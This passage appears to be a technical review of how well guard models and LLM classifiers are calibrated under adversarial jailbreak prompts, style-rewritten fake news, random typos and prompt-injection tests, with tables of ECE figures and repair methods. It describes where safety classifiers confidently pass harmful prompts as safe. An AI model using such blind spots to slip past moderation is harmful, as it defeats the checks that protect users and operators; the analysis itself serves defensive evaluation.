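ECE was much higher on the adversarial prompts for Llama-Guard2, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard. It was almost unchanged for Llama-Guard and lower for both Aegis models, which were already badly calibrated on plain requests. The two sets do not contain versions of the same requests, so the differences are only a rough measure of the calibration shift.

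Prompt length does not explain the high calibration errors. Liu and colleagues divided the adversarial prompts into three groups by length and found high ECE in all of them. Llama-Guard3's ECE was 0.496 on the shortest prompts and 0.334 on the longest.

The guard models were better calibrated when they labelled chatbots' responses to these prompts. Every model that could do both tasks had a lower ECE on responses (0.121 to 0.308) than on prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the adversarial prompts differ more from the guard models' training data than the responses do. Calibration also varied with the chatbot. WildGuard's ECE was 0.092 on responses from Qwen and 0.373 on those from Koala, but these groups contain only about 60 responses each, so part of the difference may be noise.

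### Underconfidence behind a high ECE

WildGuard had an ECE of 0.349 on the adversarial prompts, even though its F1 score was 92.8%. Overconfidence cannot explain most of this calibration error, because it cannot add more to ECE than the model's error rate. Liu and colleagues cite the result as a reason to doubt WildGuard's reliability, and they describe guard models in general as overconfident.

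The F1 score gives a limit on that error rate. Suppose every prompt in the set is harmful. There can then be no false alarms, and the share of prompts that WildGuard caught is

F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.928 / 1.072 = 0.866

WildGuard would have missed 13.4% of the prompts, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.134 of its ECE. At least 0.215 must come from underconfidence. WildGuard's average confidence on the prompts it labelled correctly was therefore at most about 0.75.

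WildGuard's F1 score of 92.8% for detecting harmful prompts means that it misclassified at most 13.4% of the adversarial prompts. Liu and colleagues do not say how many of these prompts are safe, but the limit holds for any proportion, because correctly letting safe prompts through raises accuracy without changing the F1 score.

Two other sets contain only harmful prompts. They allow a more direct check because Liu and colleagues report how many of these prompts the three Llama-Guard models missed. Subtracting the share missed from ECE gives the least that underconfidence could have contributed to ECE.

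| Dataset and model | Share missed | ECE | From underconfidence, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests, Llama-Guard | 0.130 | 0.326 | 0.196 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, Llama-Guard2 | 0.080 | 0.265 | 0.185 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, Llama-Guard3 | 0.010 | 0.076 | 0.066 |
| Plain HarmBench, Llama-Guard | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.183 |
| Plain HarmBench, Llama-Guard2 | 0.113 | 0.303 | 0.190 |
| Plain HarmBench, Llama-Guard3 | 0.021 | 0.088 | 0.067 |

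These models were underconfident on many harmful prompts that they labelled correctly, even without an adversarial prompt. This is compatible with the histograms if the models are very confident when they answer "safe", including when they are wrong, and less confident when they answer "unsafe". Their responses to a blank prompt also suggest this pattern. WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 0.995 when the prompt was just a space, and still 0.92 when it was the single word "unsafe".

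If an operator sent only the low-confidence decisions of such a lopsided guard model to human reviewers, they would see many harmful prompts that the model had already labelled correctly, but none of the harmful prompts it had confidently passed as safe. Liu and colleagues show no reliability diagram for the adversarial set, so it is unknown how many of WildGuard's misses were confident.

Llama-Guard's main problem was that it mislabelled many of the adversarial prompts, whereas WildGuard labelled most of them correctly but with low confidence. With two labels, ECE cannot exceed 1 minus half the accuracy, so Llama-Guard's ECE of 0.693 means that it labelled at most 61% of the prompts correctly. WildGuard labelled at least 87% correctly.

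### Why a repair helps some models and harms others

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce these errors without retraining by fitting temperature scaling to 450 prompts from another benchmark, XSTest. This barely changed ECE on the adversarial prompts, lowering WildGuard's from 0.349 to 0.343. A single temperature moves confidence in the same direction on every prompt, so it cannot correct overconfidence in "safe" and underconfidence in "unsafe" at the same time.

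A temperature also works best on text similar to the text it was fitted to. On the 1,725 ordinary prompts, Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 0.286 to 0.260 with a temperature fitted to XSTest, and to 0.199 with one fitted to 100 prompts from the matching training set. An operator can collect a matching sample of ordinary traffic, but not of attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Contextual calibration measures the model's bias towards each label and tries to remove it:

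1. Give the model a blank prompt and record the probability of each label.
2. For a real prompt, divide each label's probability by its probability for the blank prompt.
3. Rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

Contextual calibration divides the probability a model gives each label by the probability it gives that label for a blank prompt, then rescales the results to sum to 1. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a probability of 0.995 for "safe" and 0.005 for "unsafe". If it gives a real prompt 0.90 for "safe" and 0.10 for "unsafe", the calibrated probability of "unsafe" is 0.96. The label changes from "safe" to "unsafe", which cannot happen with temperature scaling.

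Contextual calibration lowered ECE on the adversarial prompts for five of the six models. The size and direction of the change mostly depend on which label the model favoured when given a blank prompt, and how strongly. Llama-Guard2 strongly favoured "safe", so the correction moved it towards "unsafe" and cut its ECE from 0.596 to 0.350. Aegis-Guard-Permissive had almost no bias, and its ECE barely changed. Aegis-Guard-Defensive favoured "unsafe", so the correction moved it towards "safe" and raised its ECE from 0.404 to 0.545.

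Contextual calibration lowered WildGuard's ECE from 0.063 to 0.001 on the plain HarmBench requests, which are all harmful, but raised it from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of the prompts are safe. A method that shifts predictions towards "unsafe" will appear to work very well on a test set with no safe prompts. Consistency training, the 2025 method that teaches guard models to give paraphrases similar scores, has yet to be tested on adversarial prompts.

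### The same news in another style

Singh and colleagues asked three language models from 2023 and 2024 whether news articles were real or fake. The models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters and had not been trained for this task. The articles came from three datasets: PolitiFact (90 test articles), GossipCop (1,584) and LUN (1,500).

The adversarial versions come from a 2024 study by Jiaying Wu, Jiafeng Guo and Bryan Hooi, who used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the articles. It rewrote fake articles in the style of CNN or The New York Times, and real ones in the style of the tabloids National Enquirer or The Sun. Pairing each reputable outlet with each tabloid gives four test sets. The rewriting used each article's true label but no output from the models that Singh and colleagues later tested.

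The table gives averages over the four sets, calculated from the changes that Singh and colleagues report. The last column uses the rule that mean confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, rewritten | ECE, clean | ECE, rewritten | Mean confidence when rewritten, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, PolitiFact | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.120 | 0.386 | 0.84 |
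| LLaMA-3, LUN | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.016 | 0.335 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-3, GossipCop | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.173 | 0.451 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, PolitiFact | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.182 | 0.535 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, LUN | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.070 | 0.403 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5, GossipCop | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.289 | 0.558 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, PolitiFact | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.075 | 0.330 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, LUN | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.048 | 0.302 | 0.81 |
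| Mistral, GossipCop | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.176 | 0.404 | 0.81 |

ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35 in every case. On the most damaging of the four sets, accuracy was between 31 and 41%, and the 95% interval was below the 50% expected from random guessing for every model and dataset.

Before the articles were rewritten, LLaMA-3 on LUN had the best calibration of the nine cases, with an ECE of 0.016, so its mean confidence must have been between 0.85 and 0.89. Rewriting lowered its accuracy by 38 percentage points, to 49%, and raised its ECE to 0.335. Its mean confidence also fell, by at least three points but probably by little more. With that accuracy and ECE, the classifier must have been far too confident on most articles or very underconfident on many that it classified correctly, and the first is much more likely here.

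Singh and colleagues applied each model's last calculation, which turns internal numbers into token probabilities, after every layer to see how the answer developed. On original articles, the answer emerged about two thirds of the way through the network. Confidence then rose too high, and the last layers reduced it. On rewritten articles, they report that confidence stayed near 0.95 in the upper layers, a figure that does not describe the final answers.

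The limits in the table suggest that the last layers still reduced confidence on rewritten articles, at least in LLaMA-3 and Mistral, whose final averages on LUN were at most 0.82 and 0.81. The reduction was much smaller than the loss of accuracy. Only Qwen2.5 could have had a final average close to 0.95.

### Sober and sensational rewrites

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues compared four tones, two sober ("objective and professional" and "neutral") and two lurid ("sensational" and "emotionally triggering"). GPT-3.5 had rewritten articles from the training portion of each dataset in these tones, regardless of the articles' true labels.

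| Tone of rewrite | Change in ECE across the nine cases |
|---|---|
| Objective or neutral | −0.03 to +0.10 |
| Sensational or emotional | +0.22 to +0.40 |

The two ranges do not overlap, so rewriting alone did not ruin calibration. On GossipCop, sober rewrites raised accuracy slightly. Singh and colleagues suggest that an alarmist tone makes every article look fake. A model that called every article fake would be 50% accurate on a balanced set. Making the fake articles sound respectable as well could push accuracy below 50%, as it did in the adversarial sets.

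The choice of tabloid seems to have mattered more than the choice of reputable outlet. LLaMA-3's accuracy on LUN was about 37% when real news imitated the National Enquirer and about 59% when it imitated The Sun, whether fake news imitated CNN or The New York Times. This also suggests that lurid versions of real news were the main source of errors. Counting errors separately for real and fake articles would settle the question, but Singh and colleagues leave that to future work.

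They acknowledge several other limits. All the rewrites came from GPT-3.5, whose sensational prose may be unusually uniform. The experiment also lacked a control task, such as classifying the rewritten articles by topic, to show whether a sensational style harms all classification or only judgments about truth. PolitiFact has only 90 test articles, so LLaMA-3's 33% accuracy on the worst set has a 95% interval of 25% to 44%.

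The labels may also be unreliable, because each rewritten article keeps the label of its original, and a sensational version of a true story may exaggerate the facts. If it does, "fake" is a partly reasonable answer, but it is still counted as an error. As with synonym attacks, people would have to check a sample of the confident errors to find out how many are really wrong.

### Random typos

Delaunay's experiment tested typos that had no target. They swapped or replaced letters in 5, 10 or 20% of the longer content words but left words such as "not" and "never" intact. The experiment used 150 texts from each of three datasets: e-SNLI (ordinary sentence pairs), HANS, and a set of artificial notes about emergency patients, to be sorted by urgency.

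The table shows the changes for Tev1-0.8B, the smallest decision model, when it had to choose from a list of answers. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Dataset | Words with typos | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5% | −0.020 | +0.001 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| e-SNLI | 10% | −0.067 | +0.008 (−0.03 to 0.06) |
| e-SNLI | 20% | −0.100 | +0.030 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| HANS | 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 (0.00 to 0.00) |
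| HANS | 10% | −0.027 | +0.060 (0.01 to 0.10) |
| HANS | 20% | −0.133 | +0.069 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
| Patient notes | 5% | −0.013 | +0.015 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| Patient notes | 10% | −0.007 | −0.001 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Patient notes | 20% | −0.013 | −0.011 (−0.03 to 0.04) |

Delaunay repeated the test with yes-or-no questions, for a total of 18 intervals. Only one is entirely above zero, which is about what chance would produce if typos had no effect. HANS probably has zeros at 5% because its sentences are so short that 5% of their words usually rounds down to none.

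The experiment is too small to show that typos leave calibration unharmed. The interval for HANS at 20% extends to 0.15, which would be a serious loss of calibration. Accuracy clearly fell there. For the yes-or-no version it dropped by 14 points, while ECE went down slightly. Delaunay suggests that the typos broke up the matching words that lead the model to make confident errors on HANS.

Confidence fell somewhat in response to the typos. On 300 clean HANS pairs, Tev1-0.8B had a mean confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 66%. If these figures also hold for the 150 pairs in the typo test, accuracy fell by 13 points to 53% at 20% typos. With an ECE of 0.28, mean confidence would then have been at most 0.81, a drop of at least 6 points. LLaMA-3's accuracy on LUN fell by 38 points, while its confidence probably fell by only 3 to 7 points.

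Typos changed fewer of the larger models' answers. When 20% of the words in e-SNLI had typos, 17% of Tev1-0.8B's answers changed, compared with 8% for the 4-billion-parameter version and 5% for the 9-billion-parameter Nimble. The choice of clean dataset affected the smallest model's calibration more than any amount of noise did. Its ECE was 0.037 on clean e-SNLI and 0.213 on clean HANS.

### Noise and attack

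Random typos and adversarial edits can change the same number of letters and have very different effects. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe the difference mathematically. Let D(x, x′) measure how far a model's probabilities move when an edit turns text x into x′. A test with random edits estimates the average of D, whereas an attacker looks for its maximum, and

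average of D over random edits ≤ maximum of D over permitted edits

A random edit can be far less likely to change the label than a search over all permitted edits. Suppose a review has 500 permitted edits and 5 of them change the label. A single random edit succeeds 1% of the time, but a search that tries all 500 always succeeds. In the 2020 attacks on RoBERTa, synonym swaps chosen by their effect on the model's probabilities likewise succeeded more often than random ones.

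A classifier whose ECE changes little under random typos may still become much less calibrated under an attack such as DeepWordBug, which selects which words to misspell. The small changes do show that altering the text is not enough to produce the large gaps between confidence and accuracy found under attack, and that the alterations must also push the classifier towards a wrong answer.

Style rewriting falls between these cases. The wording was chosen without querying the tested models, but the outlet styles were chosen to make true stories look false and false ones look true. Even this crude targeting raised ECE several times as much as the heaviest typos did, although the experiments used different models and tasks.

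### Detectors tested on injected instructions

Delaunay also tested the decision models as guards against prompt injection, which is text written to override an AI system's instructions. The test used 250 texts, half of them attacks from an existing collection. Fifty of the harmless texts contained suspicious words such as "password" or "override".

| Detector | Attacks caught | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
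| Tev1-0.8B | 9.6% | 54.4% | 0.288 |
| Tev1-4B | 70.4% | 85.2% | 0.045 |
| Nimble-9B | 69.6% | 84.8% | 0.065 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 80.0% | 90.0% | 0.035 |
| Clef-27B | 95.2% | 97.6% | 0.014 |
| Gemma4-8B, letters | 63.2% | 81.6% | 0.154 |
| Gemma4-8B, written probabilities | 60.8% | 80.4% | 0.179 |

Tev1-4B and Gemma4-8B had similar accuracy but very different calibration. Overconfidence can raise a classifier's ECE no higher than its error rate. With letters, Gemma4-8B had an error rate of 18.4% and an ECE of 0.154, which is 84% of that maximum. Tev1-4B's ECE was only 30% of its maximum. When Tev1-4B missed an attack, it was probably much less confident than Gemma4-8B that the text was harmless.

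These figures are far better than those for the 2024 guard models on adversarial prompts, but they don't prove that newer models are better calibrated under attack. They come from different texts, half of which are harmless, so a model can lower its ECE by classifying ordinary questions correctly with high confidence. Running WildGuard and the decision models on the same prompts would allow a fair comparison.

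### What live traffic would add

None of these studies measured calibration in a working moderation system. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't easily be interpreted as probabilities. The test set closest to live traffic was ToxicChat, which contains 2,853 prompts from users of an online chatbot demonstration, 13% of them toxic. Llama-Guard's ECE on this set was 0.110, one of its lowest, yet it missed 53% of the toxic prompts. These misses had little effect on the ECE because toxic prompts were rare.

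Delaunay notes that operators would have to adjust thresholds and calibration to the share of attacks in real traffic. Tev1-4B raised no false alarms on the 125 harmless texts, but with so few texts its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.9%. If 100 of 10,000 messages were attacks, the model would catch about 70 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 99 harmless messages, and only 42% of its alarms would be correct. With a rate of 2.9%, only 20% would be correct. All its alarms were correct on the balanced test set, so a reliability diagram from that test could badly overstate how likely a confident alarm is to be correct in practice.

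To measure calibration in live use, an operator would need to have people label a random sample of messages from each confidence bin, including messages that the guard model passed as safe. Many moderation teams see mainly the messages that their system flags or users report, and they can't estimate from those how often a confident "safe" is wrong.
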